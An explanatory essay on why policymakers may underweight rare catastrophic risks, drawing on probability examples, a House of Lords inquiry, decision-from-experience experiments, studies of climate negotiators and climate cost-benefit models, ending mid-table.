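# How limited information can lead policymakers to underestimate extreme risks

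## Extreme risks and the ways limited information can hide them

An extreme risk is an unlikely event that would cause a very large loss. The usual examples are a pandemic that kills millions, a nuclear war, and a solar storm that knocks out power and satellite navigation for weeks. Many researchers now add disasters caused by advanced artificial intelligence. In most years none of these happens, but over a century or two they may cause most of the harm from all risks, so governments have to decide how much to spend on preventing them. They have little evidence to guide that decision because rare events provide few past cases to study.

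Economists, psychologists and scholars of public administration have long suspected that policymakers give extreme risks too little weight when information is poor. This is an empirical claim that could be false, or true only of some risks and institutions. Governments have at times spent heavily to guard against disasters that never came.

In *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a House of Lords committee found no single accepted meaning of "extreme risk" and wrote its own definition based on impact, covering events that would damage many aspects of society and compromise the government's strategic objectives. Hilton, in *Written evidence (RSK0092)* to the same committee, suggested numerical criteria, such as thousands of deaths or tens of thousands of people harmed. Neither definition requires the event to be unlikely. Requiring a low probability would narrow the subject to cases where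 there is little to learn from experience, and would exclude slow, already visible problems such as antimicrobial resistance, which the committee included.

A probability distribution assigns a probability to each possible outcome, and its tail is the part containing the rare, very large outcomes. Adult height has a thin tail. Nobody is twice as tall as the average, and one very tall person hardly changes the average of a crowd. In a fat tail, probabilities fall so slowly as outcomes get larger that rare outcomes can dominate the average. Financial losses are a standard example, since one crash can outweigh years of ordinary trading days. An average loss estimated from a period without a crash will probably be far too low.

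### A disaster that most careers never meet

Analysts compare rare disasters with routine nuisances using expected loss, which is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose an event has a 2% chance of happening in any year, independently of other years, and causes a loss of 1,000 units, such as lives or millions of pounds. The expected loss is 0.02 × 1,000, or 20 units a year. The median annual loss is zero, because the event doesn't happen in most years. An official who serves for 20 years has a 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, chance of never seeing it.

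If an official can remove the risk entirely for 10 units a year, the programme costs half the expected annual loss. Over a 20-year career it costs 200 units. In two out of three such careers the disaster would not have happened anyway, so the programme prevents nothing, and a critic who looked only at the record would call it a waste.

A real official would have to estimate the 2% annual probability that the official in this example knows, and 20 years without the event provide little evidence for doing so. At the conventional 95% level of confidence, they rule out only annual probabilities above about 14%, which is seven times the true figure. They are also consistent with a probability of zero. An observer would need to watch for 35 years to have a better than even chance of seeing the event at least once.

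Societies sometimes learn to manage shared problems such as overfishing because they see the damage and adjust. In *The tragedy of the uncommons*, the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener (2016) argued that they cannot learn this way about rare catastrophes, and that this inability to learn from experience is a stronger reason for precaution than uncertainty is. Many things are uncertain, but for most of them a government can try a policy, watch the results, and correct it.

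### When the experts disagree about the odds

Often nobody knows the probabilities. Economists call this ambiguity, or Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished calculable risks from incalculable ones in 1921. Deep uncertainty is the severe form, in which experts cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model that would give them. Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel count disputes over the model's structure among the most important uncertainties and the hardest to handle. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, an introduction from the American research institute RAND, also includes disagreement about how to value the outcomes in its definition.

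Summarizing models that disagree can also hide an extreme risk. For example, a planner has five models that estimate the annual chance of the same 1,000-unit disaster, and finds them equally credible. Four put the chance at 0.1% and one puts it at 10%. The median is 0.1%, but the mean is (4 × 0.1% + 10%) ÷ 5, or 2.08%. The expected loss is 1 unit a year using the median and 20.8 units using the mean. A planner who uses the median therefore leaves out about 95% of the expected loss, even while accurately reporting what most of the models found.

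If each model has a one-in-five chance of being correct, as the planner assumes, the overall chance of disaster is the average of their estimates, so the mean is the right number for this purpose. But that assumption may be wrong. The 10% model may be bad, and a planner who always averages gives a lot of influence to whoever builds the most alarming model. Suppose the planner cuts that model's credibility from 20% to 2% and shares the rest among the other four. The mean falls to about 0.3%, which is still three times the median, so the outlier matters even to someone who thinks it is almost certainly wrong. But the expected loss also falls by a factor of seven, and under deep uncertainty there may be no evidence to settle whether 20% or 2% is the better figure.

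Ignoring the outlier is a mistake under almost any assumption, but the size of the mistake depends on a judgement that the data cannot settle. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the text of a public lecture, accepts that expected-value reasoning is harder to apply when probabilities cannot be calculated. It argues for keeping cost-benefit analysis anyway, because without it economists would lose a disciplined way to assess the scale of the loss. That seems right, but the discipline comes from showing which assumption drives the answer rather than from the answer itself.

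### Too little weight compared with what?

Policymakers underweight an outcome when they give it less influence on a decision than its probability and size warrant. Judging what is warranted requires a benchmark, which writers on the subject do not always state. One possible benchmark is experts' probability estimates. If specialists put the annual chance of a disaster at 2% and a ministry plans as though it were 0.2%, the ministry underweights the risk relative to the specialists. Another is expected loss, by which a government underweights a risk when it turns down protection worth more than it costs. A third is a rule that the decision-maker has announced. A regulator that promises to keep the annual chance of a disaster below one in a million breaks that rule if it licenses a plant with a one in 100,000 chance, regardless of the expected loss.

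The same decision can be a mistake by one of these benchmarks and acceptable by another. The planner who used the median of the five models did badly by expected loss. But if that planner had announced a rule of acting only when most models estimated the chance at above 1%, the decision followed the rule and was not a lapse by that standard, though the rule itself may be a bad one. Psychologists have had a similar dispute for decades. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* notes that some of them argue people look irrational only because researchers have judged them against the wrong standard.

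Calculating expected loss also requires value judgments about what counts as a loss and how much to discount future losses. The Australian Treasury lecture points out that at a discount rate of 5% a year, one life today is worth more than 8 billion lives 500 years from now. Two analysts who agree on every probability can still disagree about whether a government neglects the far future if only one of them accepts that rate.

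Whatever the benchmark, a single event cannot prove a misjudgement, though a run of many forecasts can show a bias. An event with a 2% annual chance happens about one year in 50, so neither a disaster nor a quiet year shows whether a planner who said 2% was right. Each year's outcome should still inform the next decision. If the disaster in the five-model example struck next year, the planner's confidence in the 10% model should rise from 20% to about 96%; a year without it should lower that confidence only to about 18%. The fair test of a past decision is whether it made sensible use of what people knew, or could easily have found out, when they took it.

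### Where the weight can get lost

Extreme risks can get too little weight at three stages: when researchers and officials choose what to study, when analysts summarise the findings for decision-makers, and when decision-makers act on the summary. The British system that the House of Lords committee examined in 2021 illustrates all three. That system centred on the National Security Risk Assessment, an internal government document whose 2019 edition covered about 130 risks.

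Officials chose which risks to include by how likely each was to occur in the next two years. An event with a 2% annual chance has about a 4% chance of occurring in that time, so a short horizon makes a serious long-run danger look minor. Roger Hargreaves, who directed the responsible secretariat, defended the choice by saying that it is less certain how a risk will develop over a longer period. Sir Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told the committee, "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer."

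The assessment also treated most risks one at a time, which misses failures that spread. Jim Hall, an infrastructure researcher, described an analysis in which 15% of homes were at risk of flooding but 60% depended on infrastructure that was at risk. Academics also overlook some risks. The Australian Treasury lecture attributes economists' neglect of extinction to tools suited to marginal changes and to risks that can be priced.

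*How findings reach officials.* For each risk, the responsible department wrote one reasonable worst-case scenario, a severe but plausible case between the most likely outcome and the worst conceivable one. The committee fairly called it a planning tool and "not a prediction", but a single scenario cannot convey the range of worse outcomes. Analysts then scored the scenario's impact from one to five on several dimensions, including human welfare, economic damage and security, and averaged the scores. Each extra point represented a tenfold increase in impact.

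Under this kind of scoring, a scenario that rates five on human welfare and one on each of six other dimensions has an average score below 1.6, close to the bottom of the scale. Averaging the underlying impacts instead, treating the dimensions as comparable, would correspond to a score of about 4.2. Sir John Beddington, a former chief scientific adviser, told the committee that the averaged score was not meaningful.

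*How officials decide.* Even a good summary can have little effect on spending. Piers Millett, a biosecurity specialist, warned the committee that it is easy to focus on how likely an event is and forget that some very unlikely events are too large to ignore. The committee concluded that the government had a "traditional disincentive" to invest in protection against possible risks, especially improbable ones with a high impact.

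The committee's evidence is mostly testimony from the 85 witnesses it heard in person. This is good evidence about procedures such as the two-year window, but weaker evidence of how much the government underweighted extreme risks, since nobody compared British spending on each risk with a benchmark. In its *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), the UK Government agreed with "the spirit" of the report, which is a smaller concession than it may seem.

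Extreme risks can be neglected at different stages, and each stage needs a different remedy. Better training for ministers will not fix summaries that leave out the most extreme outcomes. If ministers already understand those outcomes but decline to pay for protection, improving the summaries will not help either. Errors at different stages can also cancel out, as when analysts understate an extreme risk and a nervous minister gives it more weight than their analysis supports.

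### Neglect without a mistake, and alarm without a reason

A government can neglect an extreme risk even when it judges the risk correctly. Prevention imposes immediate costs on people who notice them, while its benefits come later and are spread thinly over many people. The benefits also cross borders, so each country has reason to hope that another will pay for disease surveillance or AI safeguards. The Australian Treasury lecture explains that protection benefits society more than it benefits whoever pays for it. An official who understands the odds perfectly may therefore still do too little, given the expected loss to everyone, and elections can make the problem worse.

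Incentives can stop good information from getting through. *Cassandra's Curse* (Colo, 2022) analyses a game in which many players contribute to a common harm and an expert who cares only about the general welfare advises them on how bad it will be. The players cannot verify the advice, and they can work out that the expert has a motive to exaggerate so that everyone holds back. When there are many players, or when the damage is not severe, they ignore the expert at equilibrium (the point at which nobody gains by changing strategy) and act on what they already believed. This theorem about a model does not establish how real governments treat scientists, but it does show that officials can understand a warning and still disregard it.

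Short-term incentives and lack of time may matter as much. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people who worked on the governance of AI or biotechnology, including civil servants in Britain, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission. Several described incentives that reward short-term work. Another blamed a lack of time, and compared lawmakers to single parents with three jobs. The researchers recruited participants through trusted contacts and those contacts' networks, and they do not claim that the answers represent policymakers in general.

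People also overreact, because they tend to overestimate the probability of events that come easily to mind, such as a recent attack or a widely reported accident. Earlier experiments had suggested that the same people overestimate rare events when asked for a probability but underweight them when making choices. Szollosi, Liang and Konstantinidis (2019) re-examined this apparent paradox in *Simultaneous Underweighting and Overestimation of Rare Events*. Wiener suggests that the public tends to worry more than experts about vivid dangers it has lived through, while experts worry more than the public about catastrophes that are rare and outside anyone's experience. He also warns that precaution against a rare catastrophe can itself misplace priorities or create another catastrophic risk.

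## Experiments on how people and policymakers weigh rare outcomes

Whether people give a rare outcome too much or too little weight depends a good deal on how they learned about it. People who read the odds tend to choose as if the rare outcome were more likely than it is, while people who work out the odds from a run of past cases tend to choose as if it were less likely. Psychologists call this the description-experience gap. It matters for government because officials learn about extreme risks both from reports that state a probability and from careers in which no extreme event happens.

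Researchers infer how much weight people give rare outcomes from the choices they make. In prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people multiply the value of each outcome by a decision weight that can be larger or smaller than its probability. Erev describes one of their problems in *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems* (2024). Participants chose between losing 5 for certain and a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 5,000. The expected loss is 5 either way, and 80% took the certain loss. A dislike of large losses alone would produce the same choice, so the evidence that people overweight rare outcomes comes from the pattern across many such problems.

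### Reading the odds and sampling them

*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004) is the best-known test of the gap. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues recruited 100 students at the Technion, a university in Haifa, and gave each student three of six problems. Every problem was a choice between two gambles. Half the students read the outcomes and probabilities on a screen. The other half saw two unmarked buttons. Each click drew a random outcome from that button's gamble for free, and students could click as often as they liked before choosing which gamble to play once for real money, at two cents a point.

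Each uncertain gamble in the table pays nothing when its listed outcome does not occur. The last two columns give the share of students who chose the gamble with the better average outcome.

| Problem | Better average | Worse average | Rare outcome | After reading | After sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% chance of 4 | 3 for certain | 20% chance of nothing | 36% | 88% |
| 2 | 20% chance of 4 | 25% chance of 3 | 20% chance of 4 | 64% | 44% |
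| 3 | Lose 3 for certain | 10% chance of losing 32 | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| 4 | Lose 3 for certain | 80% chance of losing 4 | 20% chance of losing nothing | 28% | 56% |
| 5 | 10% chance of 32 | 3 for certain | 10% chance of 32 | 48% | 20% |
| 6 | 2.5% chance of 32 | 25% chance of 3 | 2.5% chance of 32 | 64% | 12% |

Problem 3 is the closest to an extreme risk. The certain loss of 3 works like an insurance premium against a loss of 32, and it is slightly less than the gamble's expected loss of 3.2. The certain loss was chosen by 16 of the 25 students who read the odds (64%) and 7 of the 25 who sampled (28%). Across the six problems, the two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points, always in the direction expected if sampling leads people to underweight rare outcomes. The difference was too small to rule out chance only in problem 2.

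The students who sampled drew a median of 15 times per problem, or about seven times from each button. Someone who draws seven times has a 48% chance (0.9⁷) of never seeing a 10% outcome, and even with 15 draws from the same button the chance is 21%. For the 2.5% prize in problem 6, the chance of missing it in seven draws is 84%. In problem 5, 18 of the 25 students never saw the prize of 32, compared with the 12 expected if each had drawn exactly seven times. The students who stopped after a few draws probably account for some of the excess.

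Students who did see the rare outcome usually saw it too seldom. Hertwig and colleagues illustrate why with an example in which 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble whose rare outcome has a 10% chance. About 285 people see it twice, the expected number, while 323 see it more often and 392 see it once or never. In the actual experiment, 78% of students saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied.

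The paper opens with the example of the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, after which about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure. Parents read that number, while doctors also remember their own patients. A doctor who has vaccinated 5,000 children has about a 70% chance of never having seen such a seizure, so a doctor and a parent can disagree about the vaccine while accepting the same statistic.

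### The objection that the samples were unlucky

Fox and Hadar argued in 2006 that the students may have responded properly to misleading samples rather than underweighting rare events. As Barron and Ursino summarise the argument in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (2013), small samples usually contain too few rare events, and a standard model of choice predicts the students' choices when it uses the frequencies they saw instead of the true probabilities.

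The 2004 results partly support the objection. Students who saw a favourable rare outcome at least as often as its probability implied chose the gamble containing it 58% of the time, close to the 62% average among students who read the odds. For unfavourable rare outcomes, the figures were 50% and 36%, a gap that underweighting might explain. But students had seen the rare outcome that often in only about 33 of the sampling group's 150 choices, too few to tell whether the objection is right.

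The dispute is partly about what to judge people's choices against. The students who sampled gave rare outcomes too little weight relative to the true odds, but many of them chose sensibly given what they had seen. A government that neglects a disaster because its records are short makes a similarly reasonable mistake, but the disaster is just as likely. Better data will help if the error comes only from limited samples, but it won't be enough if people also discount the rare cases they know about.

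Barron and Ursino designed an experiment to separate the two. They had 121 students in the Boston area make 13 choices each, to find a pair of gambles that the student valued equally, such as a 10% chance of $40 and a 90% chance of some smaller sum. One group then read a description of this pair, with two cents taken off the smaller sum, and chose between them. The other group saw two boxes of 100 balls, each ball marked with a payoff. These students drew every ball, one at a time, and had pencil and paper to keep a tally. The experimenters then refilled the boxes, and each student picked one for a single draw that could pay real money. Because the students in this group had seen every ball, none of them could have an unlucky sample.

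The gap shrank but did not close. Over two versions of the task, 56% of the students who read the odds chose the long shot, against 38% of those who had emptied the boxes. This is good evidence that experience changes choices even when the sample matches the true odds, but weaker evidence of underweighting in the strict sense. The researchers found each student's point of indifference by describing gambles, and description tends to increase the weight people give rare outcomes. A student who weighted the 10% chance correctly after emptying the boxes would therefore also reject the long shot. Barron and Ursino concede that the argument from indifference is weaker for this group. They also cite Abdellaoui and colleagues (2011), who confirmed the gap for gains but found no underweighting in choices from experience.

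Their second experiment used repeated choices and controlled for sampling bias. Participants chose as if the rare outcome were less likely than it was, yet overestimated its probability when asked for a number. Szollosi and colleagues later re-examined this mismatch between judging and choosing. An official's stated probability for an event may therefore be a poor guide to how much weight the official will give that event in a decision.

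Erev reports a result that is closer to an official's situation, because the participants knew the odds throughout. They chose 25 times between losing 1 for certain and a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20, and from the sixth round they saw the outcome of each option. Before they had any feedback, they took the gamble 49% of the time, which shows only slight caution. After five rounds of feedback, they took it 65% of the time. Knowing the probability did not stop them from taking more risk after seeing that the large loss usually did not occur.

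The same review suggests that a recent disaster does not always make people more careful, contrary to common belief. In experiments with 100 rounds, a rare outcome sometimes favoured one option. Three rounds after it occurred, participants were least likely to choose that option, and they were most likely to choose it 11 to 16 rounds after. Erev suggests that this happens because people look for past moments that resemble the present one. Few past moments follow a recent disaster, so people who have just seen one rely on very few cases, most of which ended well. We can only guess whether policymakers behave this way, because a round in these experiments lasts seconds and ministers do not face 100 similar decisions in a row.

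### What negotiators in Paris did with a forecast

Most of this evidence comes from students. In December 2015, two overlapping teams tested people closer to policymaking at the United Nations climate conference in Paris.

For *COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts* (2017), Bosetti, Weber and colleagues interviewed 217 people from more than 100 countries. About half were negotiators, and eight headed their delegations. Each participant estimated the probability that warming by 2100 would fall in each of four ranges (below 2°C, 2–3°C, 3–4°C and above 4°C) if countries carried out their pledges. The interviewers then showed participants what 30 climate models projected if global emissions stayed roughly constant after 2030, and asked for the four probabilities again.

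Each participant saw the projections in one of three formats, assigned at random. The simplest was a box covering the central 90% of the model results, with a line at the mean. The second added a dot for each model outside the box. The third showed a dot for every model.

About 19% of the policymakers adopted the forecast almost exactly and 61% moved towards it, while 18% changed none of their four answers. The average distance between their answers and the forecast, on a standard measure for comparing two sets of probabilities, fell by about a fifth, from 0.41 to 0.32. For the range above 4°C, 30% of participants kept their original answer, the highest share for any of the four ranges, although three of those participants had matched the forecast from the start.

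This shows that policymakers are slow to change their minds, which is different from underweighting an extreme. Suppose the modeled chance of warming above 4°C is 5%. Negotiators who never revise their estimates give the extreme too little weight by that benchmark if they started at 1%, and too much if they started at 20%. The paper's statistical tests measure how far each answer was from the forecast and whether it moved closer, but not whether it was above or below the forecast.

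The regional results suggest that some participants gave extreme warming more weight because they held on to their initial views. Participants from emerging economies and from countries vulnerable to climate change started with probabilities for warming above 4°C that were roughly 7 to 10 percentage points higher. They also ended further from the forecast than officials from richer countries who were not negotiating. If they held on to their initial view of extreme warming, they gave it more weight than their counterparts did.

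Only 18% of participants gave four probabilities that added up to 100%, so the researchers rescaled the other participants' answers. They found much the same overall pattern when they used the raw answers. People who are unsure tend to give every option on a list a generous probability. After rescaling, this tendency pulls all four answers towards 25%, which would inflate the probability given to an unlikely range such as the one above 4°C.

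The researchers repeated the exercise with European business students in a mock climate negotiation. The paper reports 140 students in its main text but 113 in its description of methods. The students began with beliefs similar to the policymakers' but moved further toward the forecast, and 25% adopted it almost exactly. Policymakers were more confident in their first answers, with a median of 5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4 for the students. Negotiators ended further from the forecast than other policymakers, which may reflect their countries' positions. Bosetti and colleagues also say some experts may have ignored the instruction to take the emissions path as given and reported the warming they actually expected, in which case some of them seemed stubborn only because they were reasonably answering a different question.

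The format affected policymakers' answers but not students'. Policymakers were most likely to move towards the forecast when they saw a dot for every model, in every temperature range except above 4°C. The advantage was also not statistically significant on other measures, such as the overall distance between answers and forecast. Showing every model is easy and probably worth doing, but this experiment gives no reason to expect that it will correct beliefs about extreme warming.

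### Bets on unknown odds

In *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?* (2020), Berger and Bosetti studied how 80 participants from 49 countries at the same conference responded to ambiguity. They used the word "policymaker" broadly, and the group included 43 negotiators, 19 representatives of non-governmental organisations and 10 academics or other researchers. Each participant chose which of two urns to draw a ball from and could win €50 by correctly guessing its colour.

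One urn, the reference, held 50 red balls and 50 black ones. The researchers paired it in turn with three others:

- an urn with 100 balls of a single colour, which a coin toss would decide;
- an urn of unknown contents, about which one expert said that all the balls were red and another that all were black;
- an urn with 100 balls in an unknown mix of red and black.

Because participants chose which colour to bet on, they had no reason to think any urn gave them worse than even odds. Someone who cares only about the chance of winning should therefore be indifferent between all four urns, but only 18% of the policymakers were. When choosing between the urn with a known mix of colours and the one with an unknown mix, 57.5% preferred the known mix, 27.5% were indifferent and 15% preferred the unknown mix. This preference for known odds is called ambiguity aversion. It was more common among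 189 university students in a follow-up experiment, at 70.4%.

The coin-toss urn tested whether ambiguity aversion comes only from errors in arithmetic. About half the policymakers correctly treated it as equal to the reference urn, including 24 of the 58 who were not indifferent to the unknown mix. Their attitude to the urn with disagreeing experts was a much better predictor of their attitude to the unknown mix. Of the 41 who avoided the urn with the experts, 34 also avoided the unknown mix. Many of these policymakers could therefore calculate the odds correctly and still disliked odds that nobody could confirm.

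A dislike of unknown odds can favor stricter or weaker policy, depending on which option has the unknown odds. Berger and Bosetti cite theoretical work in which this dislike justifies stricter climate policy, because scientists are uncertain what will happen without action. It can instead justify weaker policy when the effects of the remedy are uncertain.

Suppose a disaster would cost 1,000 units. Two equally credible experts put its annual chance at 1% and 3%, and a programme that would remove the risk costs 22 units a year. A planner who averages the two estimates expects to lose 20 units a year and declines the programme. A simple way to represent ambiguity aversion is to give the 3% estimate three-quarters of the weight. The expected loss then rises to 25 units a year, and the planner pays for the programme.

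Now suppose everyone agrees that the chance is 2%, but two experts disagree about how well the programme, which costs 15, would work. One thinks it would remove the whole risk, and the other thinks it would remove 60%. If both views get equal weight, the programme prevents an average of 16 units of loss, so a neutral planner buys it. The same cautious planner as before puts three-quarters of the weight on the gloomier view, which lowers the average to 14, and so waits. An official who dislikes unknown odds may therefore favour action when experts disagree about how likely the danger is, but favour waiting when they disagree about how well the programme would work.

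None of the urns involved a rare event or a loss, and the researchers paid only about one participant in 50. Berger and Bosetti acknowledge that the task was very different from the decisions policymakers face at work. They cite some studies in which attitudes to urns predict behaviour elsewhere, but describe that evidence as relatively scarce.

### Elected politicians

Most negotiators are career officials, but elected politicians decide how much to spend. In *Do Politicians Take Risks Like the Rest of Us?*, Linde and Vis (2017) gave Dutch members of parliament standard gambles and hypothetical political decisions. The politicians departed from expected utility, the economists' model of consistent choice, in the direction prospect theory predicts, but somewhat less than other people do.

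Sheffer and colleagues (2018) reached less favourable conclusions about politicians in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, which compared sitting politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel with ordinary citizens. The politicians were more inclined to keep investing in a failing course and to stick with whatever policy the researchers presented as the status quo. Their willingness to take risks also depended strongly on how the choices were worded. Neither study shows how politicians weigh a disaster with a 1% chance. But a preference for the status quo would make politicians less likely to adopt any new protection, whatever they believe about the odds, and more likely to keep a programme that already exists.

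### Dividing a budget among disasters

Governments usually face several extreme risks at once. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) asked how someone should divide a fixed budget among several independent threats to human survival. Surviving one such threat is of little use if another kills everybody, so the goal, unlike in ordinary risk management, is to maximize the product of the separate chances of survival.

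In their model, risk *i* has a baseline survival probability *s*ᵢ, and each unit of money spent on it raises that probability by *a*ᵢ. If *v*ᵢ units are spent on each risk, the chance of surviving all of them is the product of the terms *s*ᵢ + *a*ᵢ*v*ᵢ. An extra unit spent on risk *i* raises this product by a proportion *a*ᵢ ÷ (*s*ᵢ + *a*ᵢ*v*ᵢ), which equals 1 ÷ (*s*ᵢ/*a*ᵢ + *v*ᵢ). The planner should therefore start with the risk that has the lowest *s*ᵢ/*a*ᵢ and spend on it until *s*ᵢ/*a*ᵢ + *v*ᵢ equals the next lowest ratio. The planner should then spend on both risks, keeping their sums equal, and add further risks in the same way until the budget runs out.

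Suppose humanity has a 20% chance of surviving one threat and a 50% chance of surviving another, and spending the whole budget on either threat would add 40 percentage points to the chance of surviving it. An even split gives a 40% × 70%, or 28%, chance of surviving both. The best split puts seven-eighths of the money into the worse threat and gives a 55% × 55%, or about 30%, chance. Money works equally well on both threats, so the best split is uneven only because the baseline chances of survival differ.

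The researchers asked Americans recruited online to solve problems of this kind, dividing $100 million among three threats, and analysed the answers of the 2,072 who passed a check on attention and understanding. Participants spread the money more evenly than they should have. They correctly gave more to threats that money could do more about, but responded far too weakly to the baseline chance of survival. In a model fitted to their choices, the weight on baseline survival was 0.97, compared with 3.63 for the best allocations. The weights on how much money could achieve were much closer, at 2.39 and 2.98. Describing the problem in terms of survival instead of disaster did not improve the allocations. Telling participants the factor by which the full budget would multiply each chance of survival did not improve them either, and 59% of the people who saw that version failed the check.

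This result does not prove that people neglect the gravest dangers, because the survival probabilities in these problems ran from 1% to 99%, so many of the disasters were likely. For extreme risks in the usual sense, the effect that participants missed almost disappears. If the chances of surviving two threats are 98% and 99.9%, the difference in baseline changes the value of a unit of spending by about 2%. That value then depends almost entirely on how much risk each unit removes. Spreading money evenly is the more serious error in such cases, at least if returns stay constant as spending grows. The researchers call that assumption unrealistic in most cases, and diminishing returns would make some spreading sensible.

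Elga and colleagues want other researchers to repeat the work with policymakers before anyone bases strong recommendations on it. They suggest, but did not test, showing officials complete spending plans, each labelled with its estimated reduction in overall risk, so that nobody has to compare individual projects directly.

### Fear and the size of a catastrophe

A second body of evidence suggests that people overreact to rare risks. In *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (2011), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Zeckhauser argued that when a danger provokes strong emotion, people focus on the outcome and overlook its probability. They call this probability neglect and say it leads people, and governments that respond to them, to exaggerate the benefits of protection.

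In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) asked people how much they would pay to avoid a painful but harmless electric shock. The median answer was $7 when the chance of a shock was 1% and $10 when it was 99%. If avoiding a near-certain shock is worth $10, avoiding a 1% chance of one should be worth about 10 cents, so participants offered about 70 times too much. When the threat was losing $20, the answers were $1 and $18, which are much closer to proportional to the odds. The payments were hypothetical, but the contrast between the two threats is hard to explain without emotion.

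This fits the description-experience gap because the participants read about a shock they could easily imagine and had not been through a run of harmless trials that might have led them to ignore it. Officials may give far more weight to a danger they first hear about through a frightening story than to one they first see as an entry in a risk register, even if the probabilities are identical. The effect also makes spending insensitive to the odds. People who will pay $7 to avoid a 1% risk may offer almost as much to avoid a 0.1% risk, and a government that follows these preferences will overspend on the least likely of the dangers that frighten voters.

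Another question is whether the public wants governments to treat catastrophes as special. Suppose that in one situation, 100 people each face a separate 1% risk of death, and in another, there is a 1% chance that all 100 die together and a 99% chance that nobody does. The expected toll is one death in both situations. Someone who prefers the separate risks is catastrophe averse.

Many people assume that the public is averse to catastrophes, and would rather have 100 people each face a separate 1% risk of death than a 1% chance that all 100 die together. Rheinberger and Treich (2017) reviewed the experiments and surveys in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* and found more evidence against this aversion than for it. One reason to prefer the shared risk is fairness, because it treats everyone alike, whereas with separate risks somebody will probably die (the chance is about 63%) while most of the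 others live. The finding weakens the argument that policymakers should give extra weight to large disasters because the public wants them to. They still have the ordinary reason to prevent such disasters, since ignoring a 1% chance of 100 deaths means neglecting an expected loss of one life. The comparison also doesn't apply to a disaster so large that nobody survives to rebuild, because the loss then goes beyond the number of people killed.

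### From gambles to government

Small samples often miss rare events whatever the psychology of the people using them, so officials face the same problem as students. Even careful training cannot solve it without more data. If the 25 students in problem 5 had pooled their draws, about seven each, they would have had about 175 and would almost certainly have seen the prize. Countries can likewise pool their records of floods, epidemics and industrial accidents. Pooling does not help with a disaster that has never happened anywhere, because no country has a record of it.

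The psychological effects are harder to apply to policymaking. Hertwig and colleagues defined a rare event as one with a probability of 20% or less, and the rarest in their problems had a 2.5% chance. The largest possible loss was 64 cents. A gap of 36 percentage points under those conditions is weak evidence of how people would weigh a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that costs billions. The experiments also do not reproduce how governments decide. Ministers have advisers, committees argue, and officials can spend months on a question, while a student in an experiment decides in a minute. Government procedures might correct individual errors or entrench them.

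Whether officials overreact to a rare risk or neglect it probably depends on how they learn about it. Officials who hear a vivid briefing are like participants who read the odds and imagine the outcome, so the experiments suggest they will overreact. Neglect is more likely after years of responsibility for a risk that never materialises, because those officials are like participants who learn by sampling outcomes, even if the probability is still on file. If so, spending on a danger should jump when someone describes it memorably and gradually fall during quiet years, even when the evidence has not changed. The laboratory results cannot confirm this prediction, and a budget that rises and falls in this way could also reflect elections, lobbying or a sensible response to new information.

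The Paris forecast experiment is the most direct evidence on policymakers' beliefs because it tested people who negotiate climate policy on a question in their own field. But the participants gave their answers privately to an interviewer, and the answers had no consequences. A negotiator who privately thinks 4°C of warming is quite likely may still defend a weak national target because their government tells them to. To connect such beliefs to decisions, researchers would need records of what officials knew, what they estimated and what they then spent.

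## Climate catastrophe in cost-benefit analysis

American regulators have to publish the estimated costs and benefits of their most expensive rules, so there is a written record of how much weight they gave to catastrophe. The main benefit of a rule that limits greenhouse gases is the climate damage it prevents. Since about 2010, agencies have often valued that damage with the social cost of carbon, an estimate in dollars of the harm from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide.

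Analysts calculate the social cost of carbon by running a model of the economy and the climate twice, the second time with an extra tonne of emissions. The model converts emissions into concentrations of gas in the atmosphere, concentrations into warming, and warming into lost output, then discounts future losses. The difference in discounted losses between the two runs is the cost of the extra tonne.

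A cost-benefit analysis can omit or understate a climate catastrophe at several steps. The climate model may leave out feedbacks, such as methane escaping from thawing permafrost, or cap the amount of warming. The damage formula may understate the harm from extreme warming. Discounting then shrinks whatever harm remains. At 7% a year, a loss of $1 trillion a century from now counts as about $1.2 billion today, compared with about $138 billion at 2%.

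In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011), Martin Weitzman examined the damage formula in economist William Nordhaus's well-known DICE model. The share of output lost is *aT*² ÷ (1 + *aT*²), where *T* is warming in degrees Celsius and *a* is 0.002388. Warming of 2°C reduces output by 1%, and warming of 10°C reduces it by 19%. If the economy would otherwise grow by 2% a year for two centuries, 10°C of warming would leave world output at 44 times today's level instead of 55 times. Weitzman contrasted this with Sherwood and Huber's estimate that, after 11–12°C of warming, more than half of today's population would live in places that become hot enough, at least once a year, to kill people in about six hours. He acknowledged that Nordhaus had meant the formula only for small temperature rises.

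Changing the formula's shape does not solve the problem. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) preferred a formula that multiplies output by e^(−*aT*²), where *T* is the temperature rise. With the same *a*, this raises the loss at 10°C only from 19% to 21%. An analyst who believes 10°C would be catastrophic has to put that belief into the model directly, because data from small temperature rises will not supply it.

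### An expected loss that depends on the cap

Suppose the chance of a loss greater than *x* in any year is 0.1/*x*, for every *x* of at least 1. The chance of a loss is then 10% for losses above 1, 0.1% for losses above 100, and 1 in 100,000 for losses above 10,000. Losses between 1 and some cap *C* add 0.1 ln *C* to the expected loss, where ln is the natural logarithm. The table compares this tail with one that shrinks faster, in which the chance of a loss above *x* is 0.1/*x*².

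| Largest loss counted | Expected loss if the chance is 0.1/*x* | Expected loss if the chance is 0.1/*x*² |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.46 | 0.198 |
| 10,000 | 0.92 | 0.200 |
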